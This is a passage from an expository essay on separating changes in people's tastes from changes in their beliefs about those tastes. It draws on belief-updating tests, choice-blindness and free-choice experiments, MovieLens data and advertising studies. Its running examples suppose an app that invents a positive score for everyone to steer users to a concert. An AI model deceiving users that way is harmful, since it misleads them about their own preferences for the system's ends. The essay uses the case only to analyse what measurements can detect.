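Instead of inferring beliefs from choices, researchers can ask people to state them. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test whether changes in stated beliefs are rational without knowing what evidence people saw. If π is the probability that a person gives to something, such as loving jazz, they define

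uncertainty = π × (1 − π)

movement = the sum of the squares of all the changes in π

For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting belief, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2π_t − 1) × (π_t − π_{t+1})

The person knows the first factor in advance, and the second averages zero because beliefs are a martingale. The honest test, taken by someone who starts at 40%, gives these numbers:

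| Test result | Chance | New belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44% | 73% | 0.107 | 0.042 |
| Negative | 56% | 14% | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Average | | 40% | 0.084 | 0.084 |

If the app instead invents a positive result for everyone, the numbers in the first row apply to everyone. Movement is then about two and a half times the fall in uncertainty, and with enough people the test will detect the difference.

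The same lie can escape detection if people start at 50%. A positive result then raises everyone to 80%, which is a movement of 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't reject any set of single moves that start at 50%. Averaging people's beliefs would catch the lie, because the average has risen by 30 percentage points.

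One person's record is rarely enough to reject rational updating. If someone's belief starts at 50% and then swings between 50% and 80%, they would have to change their mind 56 times before the simplest version of the test rejected rational updating with 95% confidence, or 30 times with a sharper version. If a person reports only their expected liking, and the researcher doesn't know the range of possible likings, any sequence of reports could come from rational updating. For example, a swing that looks large if the concert must be worth between 2 and 8 could be routine if it might be worth thousands.

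### Errors in belief that look like changes in taste

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. The events did not depend on the forecasters' tastes, so a gap of that size in beliefs about jazz would not be evidence that preferences had shifted.

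In the simple settings that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, people who overreact to evidence, or neglect what they knew before, change their beliefs too much. People who underreact, or cling strongly enough to their first impressions, change them too little. The same person may do both, depending on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone might change their mind too much in response to small daily hints from an app, and too little after an evening at the club, which is stronger evidence.

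Wrong starting beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose 600 of the thousand people would love the concert, but each of the thousand thinks their own chance of loving it is 40%. A perfect and honest test raises the average belief to 60%. Average movement is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28, while uncertainty falls by only 0.24. The difference reveals an error, but the error was in people's starting beliefs, and the app corrected it.

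Choices can fail to reveal a change in preferences. Suppose a thousand people know that the concert is worth exactly 4.4 to them. A month of music then raises its value to 8 for 400 of them and lowers it to 2 for the other 600, and they knew these odds beforehand. The average value is still 4.4, and their choices are the same as if a perfect test had shown each person a fixed taste.

The table compares this with other ways of influencing a thousand people who begin by choosing the film. Nobody foresees a change in taste, except in the row about known odds.

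| What happens during the month | Do tastes change? | Go to the next concert | Does anyone stay with the film? | Average belief that they will love the next concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test, right 80% of the time | no | 440 | yes | 40% → 40% |
| Invented positive score | no | 1,000 | no | 40% → 73% |
| Music that everyone comes to love, and half suspect it has worked | yes | 1,000 | no | 40% → 70% |
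| Music that 400 come to love and 600 to dislike, with known odds | yes | 400 | yes | 40% → 40% |
| Music that everyone comes to love without noticing | yes | 0 | yes | 40% → 40% |

The third row is case (b) from the first section, where each person thinks there is an even chance that the music has worked. Inertia and the average belief both fail there, as they should. But they also fail for the invented score, where no taste changed, and they hold in the last two rows, where every taste changed.

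The wording of the question also matters. Someone who knows that music usually grows on them can forecast today how much they will like a concert on 1 March. If they are right about the odds, that forecast is a martingale however much their taste changes in the meantime, because it already includes every change they expect. To detect a drift in taste that the person foresees, a researcher would have to compare how much the person would like a concert today with how much they expect to like the same concert in March.

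### When exposure or the observer changes the person

All versions of Frick and colleagues' main model assume that utility evolves independently of what people choose and see, which gives the model another testable implication. Suppose a second shop sells brands x and y to similar customers, but also stocks a third brand, z, for the first week. In this shop, 80% buy x, 15% buy y and 5% buy z. Brand z has taken customers only from y, so the buyers of x are the same kind of people in both shops. The following week, when both shops sell only x and y, the first week's buyers of x must split 90% to 10% in both shops.

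If seeing z on the shelf had made some buyers of x want a change, the shares would differ. Frick and colleagues say that their condition rules out such mere exposure effects, which a recommender may rely on. Comparing the two shops could show that seeing z had an effect, but not why, because customers might also have learned something about organic milk from seeing another brand.

What people consume can change them too. In a version of the model that allows this, the observer records what each person received as well as what they chose. If everyone picks the same raffle ticket, and chance decides who wins a concert and who wins a film, then any later difference between the two groups must come from what they attended. Frick and colleagues list two ways this could happen, habit, which would change people's preferences, and experimentation, which would change their beliefs. The raffle alone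 is not enough to distinguish between them.

Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) lets the observer's conclusions affect the people observed. Each person has a hidden preference state, X, that changes continuously. From public signals Y, such as purchases, the observer infers a probability distribution over X, called μ. This distribution can then affect people's current utility, the way their state changes, or both. In Pramanik's example, investors' trades reveal the mood of a market, and the inferred mood then changes how investors feel about risk. A streaming service might similarly infer that 40% of its users love jazz, use that estimate to decide how much jazz to play, and so change the percentage.

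Pramanik proves that if μ affects neither utility nor the way the state changes, the model reduces to the kind used by Frick and colleagues. If μ does affect choices, now or later, no model of that kind can reproduce the data. According to Pramanik, choice data identify how people choose now and how their choices respond over time, but not in general the equations behind those choices, because different equations can produce the same behaviour.

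These results depend on several assumptions. Small changes in X, Y or μ must have only limited effects on how the system develops, and the public signals must always contain some noise. Only a few people can be close to indifferent between options. The available choices must also be varied enough that any two different distributions of hidden states would lead to different choices in at least one case.

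The data would be hard to collect. Pramanik defines feedback by comparing how the same population would choose under two different values of μ. In the model, though, the inference always matches the actual distribution of states given the public signals, so an ordinary record shows how that population chooses under only one value. To make the comparison, a platform could take two groups of users with the same mix of tastes, base one group's recommendations on the correct estimate of 40% and the other's on a false estimate of 70%, and compare what the groups later chose.

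A difference would show that the platform's inference had influenced its users, but not whether it had changed their tastes. Pramanik's hidden state can include an investor's expected returns and private information as well as their attitude to risk. In the jazz example, it could include both θ and the person's belief about θ. The group with the false estimate might have grown to like jazz from hearing more of it, or taken the recommendations as evidence that they had always liked it.

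## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have had the same trouble telling whether a choice changed someone's tastes or revealed them. For more than fifty years, they took one well-known experiment as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. But much of the result could have come from tastes people already had.

### The free-choice experiment

In an experiment the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints or records, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Psychologists call this spreading, and measure it by adding the rise to the fall. If someone gives two prints a 6, chooses one, and then rates it 7 and the other 5, the spread is 2.

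Two theories explain why choosing might have this effect. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a close choice makes people uncomfortable because the rejected option had attractions and the chosen one has faults. They relieve the discomfort by coming to like the chosen option more and the other one less, which would be a preference shift. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by watching what they do, much as they would learn what a stranger likes. Someone who notices they picked the jazz record concludes that they must like jazz, which would be a belief shift. Both theories assume that the choice causes the spreading.

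### How fixed tastes produce the same result

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice reveals information about preferences that the first rating missed.

In the jazz example, suppose a thousand people know their own tastes. Of these, 400 love jazz and value the concert at 8, while the other 600 don't and value it at 2. Everyone values the film at 5. They rate the film accurately, but each person's rating of the concert is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. About 200 of the people who love jazz and 300 of those who don't will then rate the concert at 5, the same as the film.

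An experimenter asks these 500 people to choose, and the 200 choose the concert while the 300 choose the film. When they rate the concert again, the 200 give it an average of 8 and the 300 give it an average of 2. Its rating has risen by 3 among the people who chose it and fallen by 3 among those who rejected it, so the spread is 3, even though nobody's tastes have changed. If a fifth of each group chose the wrong evening by mistake, the spread would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. If everyone chose by tossing a coin, it would be 0.

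Chen and Risen stated this as a theorem with three assumptions: ratings reflect preferences without bias, they do so imperfectly, and choices at least partly follow preferences. Many of the older studies had a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem, because researchers often dropped the participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of them. They couldn't drop the same kind of people from the control group because they didn't know what anyone in it would have chosen.

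Researchers made a similar mistake in a study of four-year-olds and monkeys. They took three items that a child seemed to like equally, say an apple, a banana and a cherry. If the child chose the apple over the banana, they then offered the banana or the cherry. Children took the banana only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But suppose the child had slightly preferred some items to others all along. Three of the six possible rankings put the apple above the banana, and two of those three also put the cherry above the banana. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore take the banana only about a third of the time.

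To measure how much spreading occurs without any effect of choosing, Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice. Everyone chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of them chose before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it, when the choice could no longer affect either ranking.

| | Spread when people chose before the second ranking | Spread when people chose after it |
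|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The right-hand column can't be an effect of choosing. In the first experiment, it accounts for most of the spread, and the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance. In the second, Chen and Risen made the choice matter more by telling participants they would definitely receive the print they picked. The difference between the groups was a full place, just short of statistical significance.

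### What survived the criticism

The theorem is false as stated. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed this in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) with a model that satisfies all the assumptions but can produce no spreading, or even negative spreading. The proof assumes that if people rate two items a certain distance apart, the average distance will be the same the second time. But a large gap in noisy ratings is often partly due to chance. Suppose the concert is worth 6 to everyone and the film 5, and people are equally likely to rate the concert 4, 6 or 8. Those who rate it 8 will rate it 6 on average the next time. If 90% of them choose the concert, the 2-point fall counts as a spread of −2 for them and +2 for those who chose the film, so the average spread is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6.

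Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the theorem does hold when both items get the same first rating, as in the jazz example with 500 people. They agree that the experiment is flawed, because it can show a change in people whose preferences are fixed. But since the flaw doesn't always bias the results towards positive spreading, they think that decades of positive results are still some evidence.

Simulations suggest that the flaw is serious under ordinary conditions. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran the experiment 10,000 times on artificial participants with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. Spreading still appeared in the pattern that dissonance theory predicts. It was large after close choices and barely noticeable after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a drop in the rejected item's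 rating, and when both were unattractive, most came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Psychologists had taken such details as support for the theory, but noise alone can produce them.

The better experiments prevent people's existing preferences from deciding which item they choose. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. They then told the participants that two destination names would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen actually flashed a string of meaningless symbols. After the choice, it showed two destinations, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked. As with the coin toss in the jazz example, existing preferences couldn't affect the choice, so fixed tastes should produce no spreading. But ratings of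 the "chosen" destinations rose, while ratings of the rejected ones stayed the same. In two further groups, a computer openly made the choice, and neither rating changed.

Izuma and Murayama combined four results from designs that dealt with the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that journals had published only successful studies. Something about choosing modestly raises people's later ratings.

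Not every kind of choice changes what people like. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested for the effect with real money and without deceiving anyone. One of their lotteries paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. The researchers led some participants to choose it by pairing it with a plainly worse lottery, for example one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one. They led others to reject it by pairing it with a plainly better one. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one with a safer mix of prizes. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had earlier rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

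That is good evidence against the idea that the mere act of choosing changes preferences, at least for lotteries. It is weaker evidence about the two psychological theories, because neither gives much reason to expect a change here. Self-perception theory gives little because people learn nothing about their attitude to risk from taking the larger of two sums, and dissonance theory gives little because they have nothing to regret after turning down a plainly worse lottery.

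### A changed taste or a better estimate?

Even if choosing really does change people's ratings, it could be changing only their beliefs about what they like. Sharot and colleagues asked people how happy they would be in Greece or Thailand, so the ratings measured expected liking, and nobody went to either place. The participants thought their blind choices expressed a preference, so they may have treated those choices as evidence about what they would enjoy. A computer's choice gave them no such evidence, and their ratings did not change after one. Sharot and colleagues point out that dissonance theory can also explain both results, since people feel no conflict over a decision they didn't make.

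Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, offer a third explanation, in which much of the change comes before the choice. People start with only a rough idea of how much they like each option. When two options seem close, they think harder and improve their estimates, then choose the one that now looks better. Some of that improvement remains in their later ratings. On this account, deliberation changes people's beliefs about their preferences without necessarily changing the preferences themselves.

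In one experiment, 178 people rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, chose between 50 pairs and rated the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks while they were choosing. In one of these groups, people rated each pair before clicking on the snack they preferred. The snack they went on to choose had already gained an average of 4.0 points relative to the other since the first ratings, but this gain shrank to 2.1 points by the final ratings. In the other group, the ratings themselves served as the choice, and the gain shrank from 6.5 points to 2.2. People also chose faster and more confidently when the ratings had moved further apart.

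The final ratings matched people's choices better than the first ratings did. Lee and Holyoak take this as evidence against a purely statistical effect, because two equally noisy measurements of a fixed taste should match the choices equally well. The better match does not show that the estimates had become more accurate, because it would also occur if people had come to like the snacks they chose.

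The partial return to the first ratings is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people were only improving their estimates. A well-formed estimate should already account for any predictable change, so it should not be predictably higher during a choice than a few minutes later. Lee and Holyoak suggest that attention exaggerates the difference between two options while a person is deciding, and that only the difference that remains afterwards may be a real improvement. Some of the exaggeration may come from noise. In the group whose ratings served as the choice, a snack that someone accidentally rated too high was more likely to count as chosen, and its rating would then tend to fall. Lee and Holyoak also allow that people may have decided first and then moved the sliders to match.

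Nobody in this experiment ate the snacks. To distinguish a better estimate from a changed taste, researchers need to know how much people enjoy something when they have it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, describe an experiment that came closer to measuring this. Before each trial, participants decided whether to pay for the next smell without knowing what it would be. They later rated the smells they had paid for as more pleasant than before, and the free ones as less pleasant, straight away and after a week. Because these ratings were of an experience, they are better evidence of a preference shift. But participants never chose between two smells, and Johansson and colleagues think the participants were justifying the money they had spent.

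### Believing you chose what you rejected

Johansson and colleagues gave people a false belief about what they preferred. Their experiment relied on choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when they receive the opposite of what they chose. Forty participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

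Participants noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting people who said at the end that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Participants rated both faces, went through all the pairs again and chose freely, and finally rated each face on its own on a 10-point scale.

| Photograph the participant received | Chose the same face again | Final rating of first-chosen face minus rejected face |
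|---|---|---|
| The one they chose | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| The one they rejected | 56.6% | 0.2 |
| – and they noticed | 82.5% | 0.5 |
| – and they didn't notice | 43.8% | 0.1 |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because the researchers decided at random which pairs to swap. A swap therefore lowered the chance of choosing the same face again by about 37 percentage points. The last two rows are less reliable because people with only a slight preference were probably less likely to notice a swap, and they were also more likely to choose differently the second time anyway. Chen and Risen found the same problem in the older experiments. Johansson and colleagues avoid it by including noticed swaps in their main analysis.

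Participants who received the rejected face also looked at it for longer, and familiarity can increase liking. To test whether this explained the effect, Johansson and colleagues openly gave 20 other people the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people chose their original face again 78% of the time, compared with about 62% in a matching group of 20 who received the rejected face through the card trick. Looking for longer therefore can't explain the whole effect, and Johansson and colleagues conclude that people came to prefer the rejected face because they believed they had chosen it.

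A rating of a face is better evidence of a changed preference than a rating of an unvisited holiday resort, because a person looking at a face is already having the experience they are rating. In the final ratings, rejected faces scored 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 without one. But some people may have given a higher rating to be consistent with what they thought they had said earlier, without finding the face any more attractive.

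Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception theory as an explanation. In related work, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that people who missed a swap felt none of the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. If so, the process starts with a false belief, in which people take the photograph in their hand as evidence of what they like, and they then make later choices based on that belief.

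Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position is mistaken about. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares the interpretation that the person giving reasons is wrong about what her choice is with the interpretation that her choice has changed and she is right about what it is now. The second choices in Johansson and colleagues' experiment suggest that a person can first be wrong about her choice and then change it as a result of that error.

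### How long the change lasts

A person's preference between two strangers' faces is probably not very firm. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people in Sweden, participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, schools and the environment. The tablet then showed them four of their answers to discuss with an experimenter, but the software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read their answers aloud and say what they meant, while the other half also had to explain their reasons. All participants could correct any answer that looked wrong.

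Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and usually thought they had made the mistake themselves. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows how far their opinions had moved towards the false answers on a 100-point scale.

| | First experiment: minutes later | A week later | Second experiment: minutes later | A week later |
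|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered answers, compared with unaltered ones | 12.8 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Altered answers that people accepted, compared with ones they corrected | 21.6 | 13.3 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Share of accepted answers where people had changed sides | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |

The researchers emphasize the accepted answers, where the changes are large. But people chose which answers to accept, and they were more likely to correct opinions they held confidently. The first row avoids this problem because the software altered answers at random. It includes answers that people corrected straight away, so it understates the effect of believing a false answer, but it is the safer estimate of what the false feedback did. By that measure, between a third and three fifths of the change remained after a week.

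The claim that explaining a false answer strengthens the change needs similar caution. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) estimates that, across both experiments, accepting a false answer moved people's opinions by 16.6 points and explaining it added another 9.8. However, people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them, so the false answers they accepted may have been on issues where their opinions were weaker. Across all the altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, explaining made a difference of only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who spent longer explaining a false answer also did not change their opinions more.

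False feedback doesn't always affect the next judgment. In an earlier study around a Swedish election, Strandberg and his colleagues reversed people's answers on the main issues, and 92% of participants accepted a summary that put them in the wrong political camp. When asked again how they would vote, 45% had moved toward that camp. During the 2016 American election, the researchers made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate. Most participants explained the moderate ratings as their own, but their later overall judgments of the two candidates were much the same as a control group's.

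An opinion about schools also differs from a taste for jazz. A person can find out whether they enjoy jazz by going to a concert, but no similar test will tell them whether they really want the state to run the schools. If someone sincerely agrees with a policy a week after the experiment, it is hard to say what it would mean for them to be wrong about agreeing with it. They might also just remember what the tablet displayed and repeat it. These experiments show that a false belief about an opinion can last at least a week and affect what people say they think, but they can't show that the same happens to what people enjoy.

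### When a false belief comes true

In the earlier jazz example, a false belief could change someone's taste only indirectly, by leading them to attend concerts that they came to enjoy. The experiment with faces suggests that beliefs can also change tastes more directly, because people who only looked at the rejected face for longer changed less than people who thought they had chosen it. The model with separate variables for taste and belief allows for this, since a change in what a person believes about their θ can cause a change in θ at the next moment.

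Take the app that gives everyone an invented positive score. All thousand people go to the concert, and if their tastes are fixed, 400 love it and 600 would have preferred the film. Now suppose that believing the score makes a fraction c of those 600 come to like jazz by the time the band starts. Compared with the film, the average gain per person is

3.6 × c − 0.6

If c is 0, people lose an average of 0.6, as before. If c is one sixth, they break even. If c is one half, they gain 1.2, as much as they would from a perfect, honest test. None of these experiments measures c for anything like a concert, and c could be close to zero for those.

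These experiments are better evidence that a false belief can create a liking than that it can destroy one. The swaps raised the final ratings of the faces people had rejected, but did not significantly lower those of the faces they had first chosen. Similarly, Sharot and colleagues found that ratings rose for "chosen" destinations but did not fall for rejected ones.

If beliefs can change tastes in this way, how much someone likes an experience is harder to interpret. A truthful report on the way home shows the person's θ that evening, but not what it was when the app gave them the score. With c at one half, 700 of the thousand people would say they loved the concert. Those who trusted the app expected a 73% chance of loving it, so its invented scores would seem almost as reliable as they had thought.

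## Measurements that can separate the two

Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether an AI changed someone's taste or only their belief about it. To find out, they can also ask people what they expect and what they experienced, correct a false belief, compare newcomers with people who already know their taste, or measure the belief through bets.

### Asking before and after

The most direct method is to ask someone how much they expect to like the concert, then ask on the way home how much they liked it. In case (a), where the assistant's remark changed only their belief, the answers are 6.2 and 2. In case (b), where a month of music changed their taste, the answers are 6.2 and 8.

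But an expected liking of 6.2 followed by an experienced liking of 8 doesn't prove that the person's taste changed. Someone whose θ had always been 8 would give the same answers if an honest remark had raised their belief that it was 8 to 70%. The difference between expected and experienced liking shows how accurate the belief was. To detect a preference shift, researchers have to compare experienced liking between people the AI influenced and similar people it didn't.

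Suppose researchers influence a thousand people in one of the ways below, then give free concert tickets to them and to a similar group they did not influence. Everyone attends. In the first four rows, 400 people in each group start with a θ of 8 and 600 with a θ of 2. In the last row, everyone starts with a θ of 4.4.

| Influence | Average expected liking | Average experienced liking | Average experienced liking in the comparison group |
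|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Invented positive score | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Music that everyone comes to love, and half suspect it has worked | 6.2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Music that everyone comes to love without noticing | 4.4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Music that 400 come to love and 600 to dislike, with known odds | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Comparing the last two columns reveals the preference shift in the third and fourth rows. The shift in the last row doesn't show in the averages, but it does show in the individual ratings, because everyone in the comparison group reports 4.4 and everyone in the other group reports 8 or 2.

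The tickets have to be free because, if people chose for themselves, nobody in the comparison group would go to the concert. They expect 4.4 from it and 5 from the film. Even with free tickets, the comparison can't show whether the music changed a taste directly or a false belief came true before the band started.

### What people expect of films

MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and get recommendations, has collected its members' expectations about films on a large scale. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site's homepage asked members about eight films at a time for more than a year. Members who hadn't seen a film could say what rating they expected to give it, from half a star to five stars, and how sure they were. Aridor and colleagues point out that these answers, unlike records of what people watched,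 can distinguish someone who avoids a film because they are unsure about it from someone who knows they dislike that kind of film.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these guesses with ratings that the same members gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69. The guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, but overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.02 stars. MovieLens's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, and the best statistical model built for the study reached 0.59. So people have quite accurate beliefs about their taste in films, at least for the films they go on to rate.

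Those films are a small and unusual sample. Members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. The data will therefore include few cases of someone wrongly expecting to hate a film. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that people rarely followed with a rating, the correlation rose to 0.75. This correction assumes that, among guesses that look alike in the data, whether someone rates a film is unrelated to how much they like it.

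Accuracy on average can also hide errors in both directions. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on the site in which each expected star corresponded to 1.007 actual stars across 402 ratings. The fitted line had to pass through zero, so this figure can't show whether low guesses were too low and high guesses too high. The later data suggest a slight tendency of this kind. Films people expected to rate half a star averaged 0.7, and those they expected to rate five averaged 4.5. The surest people were also somewhat too optimistic. For the same guess, their later ratings were 0.40 stars lower than those of the least sure.

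Stating an expectation might influence the later rating, since people may want to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier but then said they hadn't seen. A guess can't influence a rating that already exists, yet the members' guesses correlated with their earlier ratings at 0.67, close to the figure for new ratings. Some members may have vaguely remembered the film, which would have made their guesses more accurate.

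Members also rated 1,444 films twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time. Most tastes in films therefore seem fairly stable, although some people may have been repeating an opinion they remembered. The differences include real changes in taste and random variation in how people use the stars, and two ratings aren't enough to tell one from the other.

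### What a recommendation changes

The 2022 experiment tested how recommendations affect beliefs and viewing. For each of 1,006 users, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into threes with similar predictions. In each three, they randomly picked one film that the site could recommend, one that it would only ask the user about, and one that it would leave alone. Asking about a film draws attention to it, so the films that the site only asked about show how much of a recommendation's effect comes from attention alone.

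Asking users what they expected of a film made them more likely to watch it. Over about six months, they watched 1.2% of the films assigned to be left alone, 1.4% of those assigned to questions and 3.2% of those assigned to recommendations. These figures cover only the sets of three in which the site had asked about or recommended a film, and they count a viewing only if evidence showed it was recent. Counting every new rating as a viewing raises the effect of asking from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, but this includes films that people had seen long before.

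The changes in stated beliefs were much smaller. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure people were or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. Only people who had been unsure showed an effect. For the least sure, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction, which seems too little to explain why viewing more than doubled.

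Aridor and colleagues say this understates the effect because they could measure a belief a second time only if the person still hadn't watched the film, which excluded the people whom the recommendation had persuaded most. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the share of films whose details page a user opened by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. The expectations of people who opened the page moved about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction, but these people had chosen to look and may have been more open to changing their minds. Recommended films may also have received more attention than films that appeared in a questionnaire.

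*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that recommendations work more by informing people than by drawing their attention, particularly for less experienced consumers. But the 2022 model treats how much a person would like each film as fixed, so it can't represent a recommendation that changes their taste. Comparing ratings of recommended films with ratings of films from the other groups wouldn't show whether taste changed either, because a recommendation brings in viewers who would otherwise have stayed away, and they may like the film less than those who would have watched it anyway. To measure a change in taste, researchers would have to decide at random who watches, as with the free concert tickets.

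### Correcting the belief

Another method is to correct a false belief and see whether the person goes back to their old choice. Suppose an app's invented score has led someone to buy a ticket to a jazz concert instead of a film. Researchers tell them the score was made up and offer to exchange the ticket for one to the film. If the score changed only their belief, that belief falls from 73% back to 40% and they take the film. If they have also come to like jazz, and know it, they keep the concert ticket. Researchers could do the same in a choice-blindness experiment by revealing that the photographs were swapped and asking people to choose again.

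This assumes that the correction undoes the false belief and nothing else. A person who only half believes the researchers may think there is an even chance that the app gives everyone a positive result. As calculated earlier, their confidence that they would love the concert then falls to exactly 50%. Anyone who trusts the app more than that keeps the ticket, and the researchers wrongly record a change in preference.

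A correction can also go too far. In case (b), the person's taste has risen to 8, and their belief is 70% because they think a month of music had an even chance of changing their taste. If the researchers tell them that background music changes only one person's taste in ten, their belief falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%, which gives an expected liking of about 4.8, and they exchange the ticket. The researchers then wrongly conclude that the person's taste never changed, when the person has given up something they would now love.

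Sending the person to the concert would correct their beliefs more reliably than telling them anything, but hearing jazz may also change their taste. In the mere-exposure example, the first evening raised their liking from 2 to 2.6. That increase is too small to hide a change from 2 to 8, but it could be as large as the effect of a single recommendation.

### Comparing newcomers with people who know their taste

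*Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) compares how advertisements affect people who have tried a product and people who haven't. An advertisement that informs people about the product should mainly affect those who have never tried it, because the others already know what it is like. An advertisement that makes the product more prestigious should affect both groups. In the terms used here, information changes a belief, and prestige changes a preference if it makes people enjoy the product more.

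Suppose an advertisement for the concert either raises newcomers' belief from 40% to 70%, or adds 1.8 to everyone's actual liking, and everyone notices the change. With the noisy choices described in the first section, the shares who go to the concert would be:

| | Newcomers | People who know they dislike jazz | People who know they like jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement | 35% | 5% | 95% |
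| After a belief shift | 77% | 5% | 95% |
| After a preference shift | 77% | 23% | 99% |

The newcomers make the same choices whether their preferences changed or only their beliefs about their preferences did. The clearest evidence comes from people who know they dislike jazz, because nearly everyone who likes it was going anyway.

Ackerberg tested the argument on Yoplait 150, a newly introduced yogurt, and found that its advertisements mainly affected people who had not tried it. According to Panagiotis Adamopoulos's slides, which share the paper's title, the data cover 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988 and record what each household bought, the weekly prices and the television advertisements it saw. Because the yogurt was new, nobody had tried it at the start, and because yogurt spoils, households couldn't stockpile it, which would have made their later purchases hard to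 interpret.

*Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003) uses a model in which consumers learn over time and advertising can have either effect. It also finds that the advertisements mainly informed people. The two studies are good evidence that a change in choices after advertising can come mostly from a change in beliefs. They are weaker evidence about jazz or political opinions, since few people's taste in yogurt depends much on its image.

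The comparison works only if experience has settled people's beliefs and any preference shift affects newcomers and experienced people alike. The second assumption fails for mere exposure. In the earlier example, an evening of jazz adds 0.6 to a newcomer's liking for it, but only about 0.07 for someone who has already heard twenty evenings. A real change in taste would occur mostly among newcomers, and the researchers would mistake it for an effect of information.

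The opposite error is also possible, because an advertisement might remind experienced customers that a product exists, so that they buy more without liking it any more than before. Experienced customers are also not a random group, since people who expected to dislike the product never tried it.

### Measuring the belief through a second event

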